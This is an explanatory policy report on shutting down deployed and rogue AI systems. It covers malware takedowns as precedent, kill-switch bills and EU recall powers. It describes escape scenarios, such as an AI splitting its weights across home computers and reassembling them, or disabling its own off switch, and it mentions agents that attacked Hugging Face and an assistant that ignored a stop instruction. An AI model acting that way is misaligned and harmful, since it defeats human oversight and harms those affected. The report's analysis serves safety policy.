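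The safety case against permanent copies is strongest for models much more dangerous than the one in a dental practice. Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is concerned about models that could cause a catastrophe, help to develop another model that could, or do either after somebody modified them. If a developer published one, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips to prevent people from running it, which might be impossible. Nobody knows how to predict exactly when a model will become that capable, so Barnett recommends acting early. Barnett's plan would still let people run existing models, because Barnett doesn't consider them catastrophically dangerous.

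Gomes and Barnett therefore disagree less about today's models than their titles suggest, and Gomes also supports safety tests before release. It is harder to tell how much one developer achieves by holding a model back. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. If somebody else will soon publish a similar model, withholding the weights may gain only a few months. Those months could still be valuable if people use them to fix the software the model could attack.

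One way to decide whether to release a model's weights is to look at marginal risk, the risk the release adds beyond that of existing models and tools. Bengio and colleagues warn that small additions can build up. If each of ten releases raises the risk by 5%, the total rises by 63% (1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63), even though each developer found its release acceptable compared with the last.

Gomes also argues that open weights shouldn't be singled out, because people can remove the safeguards from hosted models too. Researchers did this to one of OpenAI's hosted models with ten training examples, for less than $0.20, using the company's own service for customising models. But the provider of a hosted model can block the training examples, close the customer's account or withdraw the altered model, while the developer of an open-weight model can't do any of these once people have the files.

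The owner of an office assistant can keep its model permanently and still be able to stop the assistant. The customers in the invented fleet could keep their downloaded weights indefinitely while giving the assistants only expiring access to mail and payments.

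## Removing software from computers without the owner's help

Police and security researchers have removed malware from many thousands of private computers without asking the owners first. Intruders install malware to spy, steal or attack other machines. These removals are the closest anyone has come to removing an AI assistant whose owner has disappeared or refuses to help.

### Taking over the address

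The infected computers in a botnet regularly connect to an address written into the malware to get commands, much as the assistants in the invented fleet contact the company's server. Anyone who takes over the address can turn it into a sinkhole, which records the computers that connect to it, and may also be able to send them new commands.

A removal usually goes through these steps:

1. Researchers take apart a copy of the malware to learn which address it contacts and which commands it accepts.
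2. Somebody takes control of the address. If the operators have abandoned it, a researcher may be able to buy it. Otherwise the police can seize the server, or a court can order the hosting company to hand it over.
3. A new server at the address answers the infected computers and records their requests.
4. Investigators try the removal command on test machines.
5. Once a court has approved, the server sends the command to each infected computer when it next connects.
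6. The authorities tell the owners.

The PlugX case followed this pattern over about 16 months. PlugX is a spying program more than 15 years old, and one variant copies itself onto USB drives. According to the US Justice Department, the Chinese government paid the hacking group Mustang Panda to develop the version the group used. In March 2023 the security firm Sophos reported that every sample of the USB variant contacted the same IP address. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) describes how the two researchers took over that address in September 2023 for the French security firm Sekoia.

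The Record reports that the address cost them $7. They had expected a few thousand victims, but 90,000 to 100,000 internet addresses contacted their server every day, and more than 2.5 million did so over six months. The daily figure better indicates how many computers had the malware, since one computer can use many addresses in six months.

The hackers no longer controlled these computers, but Aimé and Meslay warned that anyone who held the address, or could intercept traffic to it, could send the computers any command. Sekoia reported that one such command would make PlugX delete itself. By July 2024 French police controlled the infrastructure, according to Courthouse News, and their command told PlugX to delete the files it had created, stop running and then remove itself.

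The FBI tested the command and found that it did not affect the computers' legitimate functions or collect the contents of their files. It obtained the first of nine warrants in August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. By then the operation had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. Security Affairs reports that France passed the removal method to other countries through Europol, the European police agency.

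NTD's *FBI, DOJ Delete Chinese Malware From Thousands of US Computers*, citing the court filing, reports that PlugX had contacted more than 45,000 US addresses since September 2023. That count includes old addresses of machines that had since moved to new ones, and computers that people had cleaned or thrown away before August 2024, so the FBI may have reached more than one in ten infected computers. Nobody seems to have published how many infected US computers the operation missed.

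Police used a software update to remove Emotet, malware that criminals used to install other malware. Emotet infected about 1.6 million computers between April 2020 and January 2021, when police in several countries seized its servers. They replaced the malware on the servers with their own file, which infected computers downloaded as a routine update. The file cut off the criminals' access and then uninstalled Emotet on 25 April 2021. It did not remove other software that Emotet had installed, but the delay gave owners about three months to look for it.

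Neither the Emotet removal nor the PlugX removal was permanent. Emotet's operators were infecting new computers by November 2021. Vumetric's *Researchers sinkhole PlugX malware server with 2.5 million unique IPs* (2024) reports that the PlugX command couldn't clean USB drives, so a cleaned computer could be reinfected by one.

### What a court has to authorise

US judges can normally approve searches only in their own district, but infected computers are all over the country. Rule 41(b)(6) of the federal criminal procedure rules lets one judge approve remote searches and seizures in other districts. The FBI uses a part of the rule that covers computers damaged without permission in five or more districts. It relied on that part when it asked to remove intruders' programs from Microsoft Exchange mail servers (Justice Department, 2021), and again for a botnet of home and small-office routers.

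The warrants are narrow. In the Emotet case, *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)* (Newman, 2021) supported the FBI's application. The warrant did not allow agents to take any equipment. Apart from the steps it listed, it did not let them copy anything from the computers or change how the computers worked.

US officers normally have 14 days to carry out a search warrant, which is probably why the FBI needed nine warrants to remove the PlugX malware. Nine consecutive 14-day warrants ending on 3 January would have begun on 30 August. An infected computer gets the deletion command only when it connects to the server, so a single 14-day warrant would miss a laptop whose owner was away for a month.

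The FBI did not warn owners before removing the PlugX malware from their computers, because the hackers might have changed the malware in response, according to TechTarget's *FBI removes Chinese PlugX malware from 4,258 U.S. computers*. The FBI told the owners afterwards through their internet providers, since it had their IP addresses but not their names.

### How far the comparison with AI assistants goes

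Suppose the company that runs the invented fleet goes bankrupt while its assistants are forwarding customers' mail to strangers, and a court lets the police take over the reporting server. If 900 of the 1,000 assistants still send heartbeats, and the runtime accepts a shutdown command in reply, the police could stop those 900 within a day or so, including any hidden from internet scans.

This works only if the assistants obey whoever holds the address, which is a serious security flaw. A more careful company would make its assistants accept only commands signed with its secret key, so the police would need the key as well as the address. They might get it from whoever is winding up the company, if it can still be found.

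OpenClaw has no such command channel to take over. If the police controlled its daily check for new versions, they might see some of the copies' internet addresses, but they couldn't remove anything from a copy with the default settings. An assistant that runs a local model and reports to nobody would not show up.

Even when a command can reach an assistant, the computer's owner may want to keep the assistant. The owners of computers infected with PlugX mostly didn't know it was there, and they lost nothing when the FBI deleted it. A dental practice that loses its assistant may also lose its appointment system and months of notes. The FBI could test whether the PlugX command affected any legitimate software, but a command to delete an assistant removes legitimate software by design.

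The US rule also fits assistants badly, because it covers computers that somebody has damaged without permission. A computer whose owner chose to install an assistant doesn't meet that description, however badly the assistant behaves. The rule might cover an assistant that an intruder has taken over, but then it would be better to remove only the intruder's changes than to delete the whole assistant. This would be harder than deleting PlugX, because the changes may be two sentences in a memory file that the owner and the assistant have been editing for months.

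The authorities could usually warn owners before removing a faulty assistant, because secrecy matters less when no hacker is waiting to respond. They should probably do it by post or telephone, since the assistant may be sorting the owner's email and an emailed warning might not reach them.

### Warning, isolating and delisting

Other companies can act without changing anything on the owner's computer.

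| Who acts | What it can do | What may keep running |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting company | Warn the customer, cut off the rented server or switch it off | Copies on other machines |
| Internet provider | Pass on a warning, block certain connections or disconnect the customer | An assistant with a local model, working on files it can already reach |
| App store or download site | Stop offering the software | Copies that people have already installed |

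Warnings are the mildest step, and a system for sending them already exists. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group, gives network operators free reports listing the addresses on their networks that have contacted a sinkhole, and Senki's *PlugX Infections* explains how to subscribe. The operator can then look up which customer was using each address at the time and warn them. This is useful for orphaned assistants because somebody is usually still paying for the connection or the server, even if they have never heard of the assistant. But the bill may go to an accounts department that ignores technical warnings.

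A hosting company can isolate a server more precisely than an internet provider can isolate an office. If the invented fleet's ten assistants at one site share an internet connection, disconnecting the site would also cut off its card payments and perhaps its telephones. Some internet providers instead put an infected customer in a "walled garden", where the customer can open only pages that explain how to fix the problem. This works fairly well for a household where somebody is using the computer, but much less well for a Mac mini running unattended in a basement.

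Isolating a computer can also get in the way of removing malware from it. If the computer's provider blocks the malware's reporting address, the computer can't receive orders from criminals or the deletion command from the police. The provider and the police therefore need to agree on who acts first.

Delisting an app, like withdrawing a model, leaves existing copies in place, and OpenClaw doesn't depend on an app store. Some stores can do more than delist. Google, for instance, can disable or remove harmful apps already installed on Android phones, which is closer to a recall than anything available for downloaded model weights.

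### Proposals for copies spread across the world

Some researchers have asked what governments could do if a dangerous AI system spread across computers worldwide and resisted removal. No AI incident so far has required the measures they discuss. Even the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on systems that OpenAI could switch off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) notes that many catastrophe scenarios depend on capabilities nobody has yet demonstrated.

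The first step is to find the computers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) suggests tracing a system through its internet addresses, perhaps with help from watermarks and tools that recognise AI-written text. The authorities could locate and turn off the data centres if the system had spread to only a few, but tracing it on home computers or a botnet might be "effectively impossible". The paper also proposes stricter identity checks at cloud companies, banks and online job sites to make it harder for the system to get money and new computers.

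*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a paper from the research institute RAND, considers three more drastic options. Vermeer chose options that the United States might be able to carry out quickly on its own, and he assumes that the AI is spreading worldwide and is an imminent, catastrophic threat. He doubts that any of them would work reliably.

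**Shutting down the internet.** Vermeer describes three ways to do this:

- Networks constantly tell one another which addresses they can reach. If all the largest networks withdrew these announcements at once, almost the whole internet would become unreachable. But the US government would need control of nearly all of them at the same moment, and most are probably based abroad.
- The 13 root servers help computers turn names such as "example.com" into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run them, nine of them based in the United States. If they all stopped, stored copies would keep most lookups working for about a day, and an AI could use the numerical addresses directly.
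- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks meet and the stations where undersea cables land. Disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. Private links and satellites would remain, and there are more than 1,000 exchange points in all.

An internet shutdown would also disrupt banking, public safety and many other services people depend on. At best, it would contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without the internet to organise the work. In the invented fleet, the 700 assistants with hosted models would stop working, but the 300 with local models could keep editing and deleting files in their offices.

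Gruetzemacher, who reviewed Vermeer's report before publication, is a little more hopeful. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), Gruetzemacher argues that a partial shutdown could still disrupt the AI, although the AI would probably keep spreading.

**Cutting the power.** Vermeer's study does not cover local measures, but it mentions cutting power to a group of data centres or a region as a less destructive option when the authorities know where the AI is. Barnett and colleagues list shutting down parts of the electricity grid as a subject for research, and say it is unclear whether this could stop a widely spread system. Laptops can keep running on batteries, and many servers restart automatically when the power returns. Gruetzemacher would reserve widespread shutdowns of power and other critical infrastructure for cases in which people were about to lose control of their future,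 because the damage to medical care, food and water would probably affect billions.

**Electromagnetic pulses.** A nuclear weapon that explodes high above the ground produces a pulse that can damage electronics over a wide area. At its strongest, the field reaches about 50,000 volts per metre, enough to put 500 volts across a one-centimetre wire and perhaps destroy the parts connected to it. A windowless building with metal walls would reduce the field to a tenth, putting 50 volts across the same wire. Vermeer concludes that nobody could know the real effect without setting off a weapon.

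Each explosion would produce a strong field over only about 100,000 square kilometres. Covering a tenth of the Earth's 150 million square kilometres of land would therefore take:

(0.1 × 150,000,000) / 100,000 = 150 explosions

The explosions would have to be spaced out, because the atmosphere takes time to recover after each one. Other nuclear powers could easily mistake them for the start of a war and fire back. The pulses could also wreck the power grid and the computers people needed to fight the AI, while Barnett notes that shielded data centres might survive. Vermeer thinks it extremely unlikely that all the conditions for success would be met, and this option seems much the worst of the three.

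Vermeer describes two kinds of AI programs that could be used against a rogue AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto the same computers as the rogue AI and use up the processing power it needs. "Hunter/killer" programs would look for the rogue AI and delete it. Both would have to break into computers without their owners' permission, as the rogue AI presumably did. Vermeer rates these programs as more likely to work than the other options, but highly speculative.

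Hunter AIs and digital vermin would both be hard to control. A hunter may be too slow if it waits for human approval, but it could become a second rogue AI if it doesn't. Its main advantage would be legitimate access to whole data centres, whereas the rogue AI would have to steal computing power. A built-in off switch for digital vermin would let people end the operation, but the rogue AI might find the switch and use it first. Gruetzemacher also regards both tools as hypothetical, and thinks they would be more useful for clearing out an AI that people had already contained than for stopping its spread.

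Removing an AI from computers could take longer than containing it. Gruetzemacher imagines an AI that splits its weights among many home computers and leaves behind a small program that monitors the news. When the news suggests that the emergency is over, the program reassembles the pieces. A one-terabyte model divided among 1,000 computers would take up only a gigabyte on each, about the size of a film, though a careful AI would store several copies of each piece in case some computers disappeared. The surest remedy would be to keep the networks off until people had replaced the equipment. Gruetzemacher doubts that anyone would accept this unless the disaster had already come close to threatening human survival.

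Vermeer and Gruetzemacher both have more confidence in preparation. Vermeer argues that agreements made before a crisis would let countries take many local measures together, which would do less damage than one global measure. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents in which AI systems interact too fast for people to follow, like the rules that halt share trading when prices fall sharply. Companies could install these now in single facilities at fairly low cost. Gruetzemacher would not generally use them to trigger the most severe shutdowns, because a false alarm could itself cause a catastrophe.

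## Who may order a shutdown, and who must carry it out

A company can stop its own assistants without anyone's permission. If it refuses, has gone bankrupt or doesn't know that the assistants exist, somebody else has to order the shutdown, and the order has to reach a person or company that can carry it out. The administrator of the invented fleet could stop 780 of the 1,000 assistants by closing model accounts and sending an update. A government would normally have to order the administrator or the model's provider to stop them.

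US law has no power designed for ordering the shutdown of an AI model. According to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the Department of Commerce had to "awkwardly" use an export law to shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models with advanced hacking abilities.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

Ted Lieu, a Democrat from California, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican from Texas, introduced a bill in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 to create such a power. U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would give it to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the government's cybersecurity agency. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to require the companies it covers to be able to:

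- stop a model from answering requests
- end users' access to it
- suspend a particular account, user or pattern of use that the company or the Secretary considers risky
- shut the whole system down

Suspending a pattern of use could work well against orphaned assistants that call a hosted model. If thousands of neglected copies of one runtime were sending stolen mail, the model's provider could refuse requests that looked like theirs and keep serving its other customers.

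When writing the rules, the Secretary would also have to consider milder steps, such as slowing a system down, disabling one of its abilities or moving its work to an earlier version, and whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure. Companies would have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it.

The Secretary would also publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, but these are due after 180 days. So companies might have to comply with the compulsory rules for three months before seeing the government's advice on how to do it.

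### What could set off an order

The Secretary could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. The bill lists four kinds, all of which have to happen outside structured testing:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- conduct that the developer or operator did not intend and that kills at least ten people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
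- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- loss of control, which means that the system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend

Loss of control is a broad category because it requires no minimum level of harm. Summer Yue's assistant, which kept deleting mail after she told it to stop, might qualify if its model was large enough. One of the bill's examples is a system that disobeys its operator in a "high-stakes context". An inbox is probably not such a context, but the examples do not limit the definition.

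In other ways the triggers are narrower than the bill's supporters suggest. Under the text, the Secretary can issue an emergency order only after an incident, though a credible risk could lead to the milder steps that companies have to prepare. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, describes the triggers more broadly, saying that the government could act when a system poses "a credible risk of catastrophic harm".

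Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the Anthropic case and the break-in at Hugging Face, but the bill might not have covered either. A model that is good at hacking but has done nothing wrong meets none of the four definitions. The Hugging Face break-in began inside a test, with a model that OpenAI had not released, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

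The government could argue that the agents left the test when they attacked another company's servers. The bill's definition of red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, requires a controlled environment, but the bill doesn't define "other structured testing". Congress could settle this by adding that an activity stops counting as a test once the system reaches computers outside the test.

### Orders, appeals and fines

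An order would have to be proportionate to the incident. The company would have to carry it out, keep the model's weights and technical records, warn operators and users where feasible, and confirm to the Secretary that it had done so. Keeping the weights would let investigators examine the model and let the company restart it if the order was a mistake.

The Secretary would then have to verify the shutdown through an audit, technical data, an inspection or some other forensic review, and would also have to report to Congress on every order. Verification is realistic for a hosted model, because inspectors can visit the provider's data centres and read its usage logs.

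A company that disagreed with an order would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. Only the company would have these rights, so a dental practice whose assistant stopped working might get a notice but could not appeal.

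After a hearing, the Secretary could fine a company up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules, or up to $20 million a day if it defied an emergency order. A company that asked for reconsideration at the last moment and ignored the order until the answer came could therefore face seven days of fines:

7 × $20 million = $140 million

The fines would hurt smaller companies more. The smallest company the bill covers earns $500 million a year from its AI system, or about $1.4 million a day, so the higher fine is more than 14 times its daily revenue. For a company that earned $50 billion a year, or $137 million a day, the same fine would be about a seventh of its daily revenue. A very large company could afford to ignore an order for a while, though the Secretary could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court.

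### Copies the bill would not reach

The bill covers an AI system only if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. For the bill to apply, the company must also operate the system or something built on it, offer the system to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism", and have earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

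| Who is involved in the invented fleet | Would the bill cover them? |
|---|---|
| Provider of the hosted model that 700 assistants use | Yes, if the model and its revenue are large enough |
| Developer of the open-weight model that 300 assistants use | Probably not, if people only download it |
| Company that set up the fleet | No, unless it earned $500 million from the system |
| Foundation behind OpenClaw, if the assistants use its runtime | No, because it offers no hosted version |
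| Customers, such as a dental practice | No |

Americans for Responsible Innovation's *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act* describes the duty as covering a company's models "including any AI agents". The definition of an AI system does include software that acts autonomously. But a large provider could obey an order completely by switching off its own servers, and this would leave the runtimes on customers' computers untouched. In the invented fleet, an order to the provider of the hosted model would stop 600 assistants. Another 100 would switch to a different provider, and the 300 local ones would not be affected:

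100 + 300 = 400 still run

The bill might apply indirectly to some open-weight models, because a company can operate a system without having developed it. It would probably cover a cloud company that ran somebody else's open-weight model for customers and earned $500 million from it, but only for the copies on the company's own servers.

The revenue test may also miss new models. A model released in January 2027 would have earned nothing in 2026, so if the $500 million has to come from a single system, the bill could not apply to that model until 2028. Congress probably did not intend this, and a court might count revenue from all of a company's large models together.

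The Secretary could narrow these gaps, because the bill requires a yearly update of both definitions. The Secretary must consider, among other factors, how developers make a model's weights available. However, a rule requiring open-weight developers to be able to shut down downloaded copies would amount to a ban on publishing the weights.

### How California dealt with downloaded copies

California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". This meant stopping the model's training and every copy of the model, modified or not, that the developer controlled.

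Under this definition, a developer could publish a model's weights and still comply, because copies on strangers' computers were outside its control. SB 1047 addressed those copies by requiring developers, before release, to take reasonable care that neither the model nor modified versions of it posed an unreasonable risk of causing critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill also required operators of very large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources that a customer was using to train or run models. This would not have helped with the 300 local assistants in the invented fleet, because they run on office computers.

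Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. A later California law, SB 53 (2025), requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require a shutdown capability.

SB 1047's definition seems better than the Kill Switch Act's wording because it requires developers to do only what they can. But a developer could reduce its shutdown duties by giving up control, so the bill's duty to take care before release was essential.

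### Where the US bills stand

Broadband Breakfast reported that the Kill Switch Act was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, after which it would have to be reintroduced. House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post, which strengthens his position. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), AI laws are expected to face a difficult path even after Democrats take control of Congress in January, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hinder the industry. Giella (2026), in *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, recalls Trump's promise to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority.

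Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, announced his own bill in September. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, reports that senators in both parties already expected no progress on AI. The AI Emergency Button Act would require anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a shutdown mechanism, but the company would decide whether to use it.

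On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single objection can block. Rand Paul, a Republican from Kentucky, objected. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) quotes him asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. Paul proposed a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy refused because another study could further delay action. Paul's worry about doctors is a good argument for limits on size or use, which the House bill has, but a weaker one for having no requirement.

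A third bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, deals more directly with unlisted assistants. Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat from New Jersey, and Mike Lawler, a Republican from New York, proposed it on 3 September, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). The bill would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a government agency, write guidance for organisations that use agents. The guidance would cover how to keep a continuous inventory of agents, verify who built and runs each one, monitor them and revoke their access, according to the Office of Rep. Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents*.

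The guidance would help only organisations that read it. It would help the administrator of the invented fleet far more than the Kill Switch Act would, because most of the work is finding the assistants and their credentials.

### Withdrawal and recall in the European Union

The EU AI Act defines withdrawal as any measure that aims to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market, and recall as any measure that aims to return a system to its provider, take it out of service or disable it after deployers have received it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. The dental practice is a deployer, but somebody with an assistant on a Mac mini at home usually isn't.

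Both definitions depend on what a measure is meant to do, so a provider can carry out a recall in the legal sense without reaching every copy. The disabling update in the invented fleet would count as a recall even though 120 local assistants kept running.

If the provider of a high-risk system has reason to think the system breaks the rules, Article 20 requires the provider to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it immediately, and to tell the deployers. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to have a stop button or something similar that lets a person halt them in a safe state.

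These duties do not apply yet. An amending law of July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Even then, an assistant that books appointments or sorts mail will usually not be high-risk, though one that ranks job applicants will be.

Under Article 79 of the EU AI Act, national authorities can already investigate a system that presents a risk. If they find that it breaks the Act, they can give its operator at most 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the operator does nothing, they can restrict or recall the system themselves. This power is of limited use against ordinary office assistants because the Act sets few requirements for them. The Act also exempts most free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk, do something the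 Act prohibits or fall under its transparency rules.

The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind that assistants use. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to request under Article 93 that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, restrict a model's supply, or withdraw or recall the model. It can first hold talks with the provider and make the provider's promises binding. A provider that refuses a request can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

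For the company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion. At $20 million a day, fines under the US bill would take 75 days to reach that amount.

The EU power is broader than the Kill Switch Act in one respect, because it applies regardless of a provider's revenue or whether the provider hosts the model. The Commission could therefore order an open-weight developer to stop publishing a model. Recall is harder to interpret, since the EU's AI Act defines it only for AI systems, not for models, and a developer can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

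### Who answers for an orphaned instance

An order to stop an assistant must be directed at a person or company, and so must a claim for compensation. Suppose the company that set up the hypothetical fleet has gone bankrupt, and an orphaned assistant at a dental practice in the EU wrongly tells a patient to stop taking a blood thinner before an extraction. The patient has a stroke. Several people and companies had some part in this.

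| Possible defendant | Why it might have to pay | Why the claim might fail |
|---|---|---|
| Company that set up the assistant | It supplied the finished product | It is bankrupt |
| Dental practice | It let the assistant send medical advice in its name | It might argue that it reasonably relied on the company |
| Maker of the runtime | A fault in the runtime caused the message | The runtime may be free software that the law exempts |
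| Developer of the model | The model was a defective part of the product | The fault may lie in the assistant's instructions or memory |
| Hosting company, if the assistant ran on a rented server | It knew about the danger and did nothing | It usually doesn't know what a customer's assistant writes |

The practice is probably the best party for the patient to seek compensation from, because it still exists, owes its patients a duty of care and is likely to have insurance. This is hard on a small business that bought an assistant and assumed somebody was maintaining it, but the practice could at least have noticed what was being sent in its name.

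The main EU law for claims against the suppliers is the Product Liability Directive of 2024. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they weren't negligent, and it counts software as a product. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026. Assistants that owners installed earlier fall under a directive from 1985, which doesn't mention software.

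A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The new directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a software update, or from the lack of an update needed for safety, while the product is still under the manufacturer's control. Being able to supply updates counts as control. So a company that could have fixed its assistants but didn't can be liable years after it installed them.

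The manufacturer isn't liable for a missing update if it supplied one and the owner didn't install it. An orphaned instance has nobody to install the update, and the manufacturer could argue that supplying it was enough. A manufacturer might also try to limit its liability by closing its update service, which would leave more assistants without maintenance. The directive gives some protection against this, because a product that nobody can repair may have been defective from the start. Courts have yet to decide how broadly that argument applies.

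The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply outside a commercial activity, so the foundation behind OpenClaw would probably be exempt. If a company builds free software into a product it sells, the company is liable for faults in that software and the volunteers who wrote it aren't. This seems fair, since the company chose the software and made money from it. The position is less clear for a large developer that gives away a model's weights and earns money from related services.

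The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a breach of privacy alone, so patients whose mail an assistant had leaked would have to rely on data protection law. If the manufacturer is bankrupt, the directive lets countries pay victims from a compensation fund but does not require them to have one. A customer buying a fleet like this one could ask the supplier to carry insurance and to agree that a third party would receive the update keys if the supplier failed.

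In the United States, liability depends mostly on state law. In California, since January 2026, a person who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend a lawsuit by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. MJ Rathbun's operator, who said that the agent attacked Scott Shambaugh without direction, could not have relied on that alone in a California court. But Shambaugh would first have had to identify the operator.

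### Who should hold the switch

In the Lawfare article *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, Frazier and Klaassen (2026) criticise lawmakers for leaving it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when its use would be justified. The current bills differ on who would decide.

| Who decides | Example | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
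| Developer | Kennedy's bill | Can act within minutes on its own servers | Loses money and customers by acting |
| Owner | The Stop Rogue AI Act's guidance | Knows what depends on the assistant | Is missing, for an orphaned instance |
| Government | The Kill Switch Act | Can compel an unwilling company | Could abuse the power or misjudge the danger |
| Specialist agency with expert advisers | Bernie Sanders's bill | Has more technical knowledge | Does not exist yet |

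Developers will always have to carry out most shutdowns of hosted models, whoever orders them. The argument for letting someone else decide is that developers can be slow or reluctant. OpenAI took days to notice its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but a government order would not have come any sooner. Giella reports that Bill Gates prefers compulsory monitoring to a kill switch because, he argues, AI systems can't yet seize computers and resist being shut down.

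Gates is right that better monitoring would have helped more in July. The case for a legal power to order a shutdown is stronger when a company knows about the danger and keeps its system running anyway. Lieu's office points out that no current rule requires developers to be able to intervene when a powerful system starts behaving dangerously. It also cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The poll question is easy to agree with because it doesn't mention who would use the capability or what harm a mistaken shutdown would do.

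Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, thinks developers who can stop their agents will release them faster and win customers in riskier markets. This is plausible for a bank choosing a supplier. But if customers value a stop mechanism that much, developers already have a good reason to build one, and the law would mainly affect developers whose customers don't ask for one.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues against the bill in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*. He doubts that the government could act under it quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. He expects companies to do only what the rules require, which would create a "false baseline of safety". He also warns that US companies could fall behind foreign ones, because American law does not govern Chinese systems.

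His doubt about speed seems justified for the order itself, since the Secretary has to consult two other officials and decide that an incident has occurred. The duty to have a working shutdown system could still save time, because the company could use the system without waiting for an order. Regular drills would make it harder for a company to comply only on paper. The bill does not require drills, although the Secretary might be able to add them by rule.

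Thierer's point about China is partly right. The bill has no exception for foreign companies, so a Chinese provider that earned $500 million from a hosted model could be covered, though the government would find it hard to collect the fine. A downloaded open-weight model would be out of reach, whether Chinese or American. The bill therefore burdens hosted services more than published weights, and it might push some customers towards local models, which are harder to stop.

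The most serious objection is that officials could abuse the power to order a shutdown. Thierer calls government control over an information system "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused", and raises the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Lawmakers abandoned a 2010 proposal for an "internet kill switch" partly because it could threaten speech and create a single point of failure, according to Reason. People use assistants to write letters, summarise news and campaign, so an official who could suspend a model or a "pattern of use" could silence many of them.

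The Kill Switch Act's safeguards, which include proportionality, a report to Congress and court review, are weaker than they look. The official who issues an order also decides the first appeal, the order stays in force during that appeal, and the term "loss of control" is broad enough to cover many minor failures. The bill also lets companies' nonpublic reports stay exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might struggle to judge whether an order was justified.

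A specialist agency might judge incidents better. The Office of Sen. Sanders' *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* describes a new federal agency with a board of independent experts. The agency would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands. It would still be part of the government, and the experts would only advise. Giving them power to approve or reject an order would make shutdown decisions more independent, but someone would then have to reach them before an urgent shutdown, even at night.

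The German broadcaster DW reports concerns that models may eventually become able to bypass a shutdown switch, whoever controls it. The switch therefore has to be outside the systems that the model can change, and an inspector could check that it is before any emergency.

A time limit would reduce the risk of abuse without slowing the first response. The Secretary could order an immediate suspension that lapsed after 14 days unless a judge extended it, much as the FBI needed a series of warrants to keep deleting PlugX. The judge could hear from customers as well as the company, and the government would have to show that the danger continued. Two weeks without an assistant would inconvenience the dental practices in the invented fleet, but they would know when they could ask for it back.
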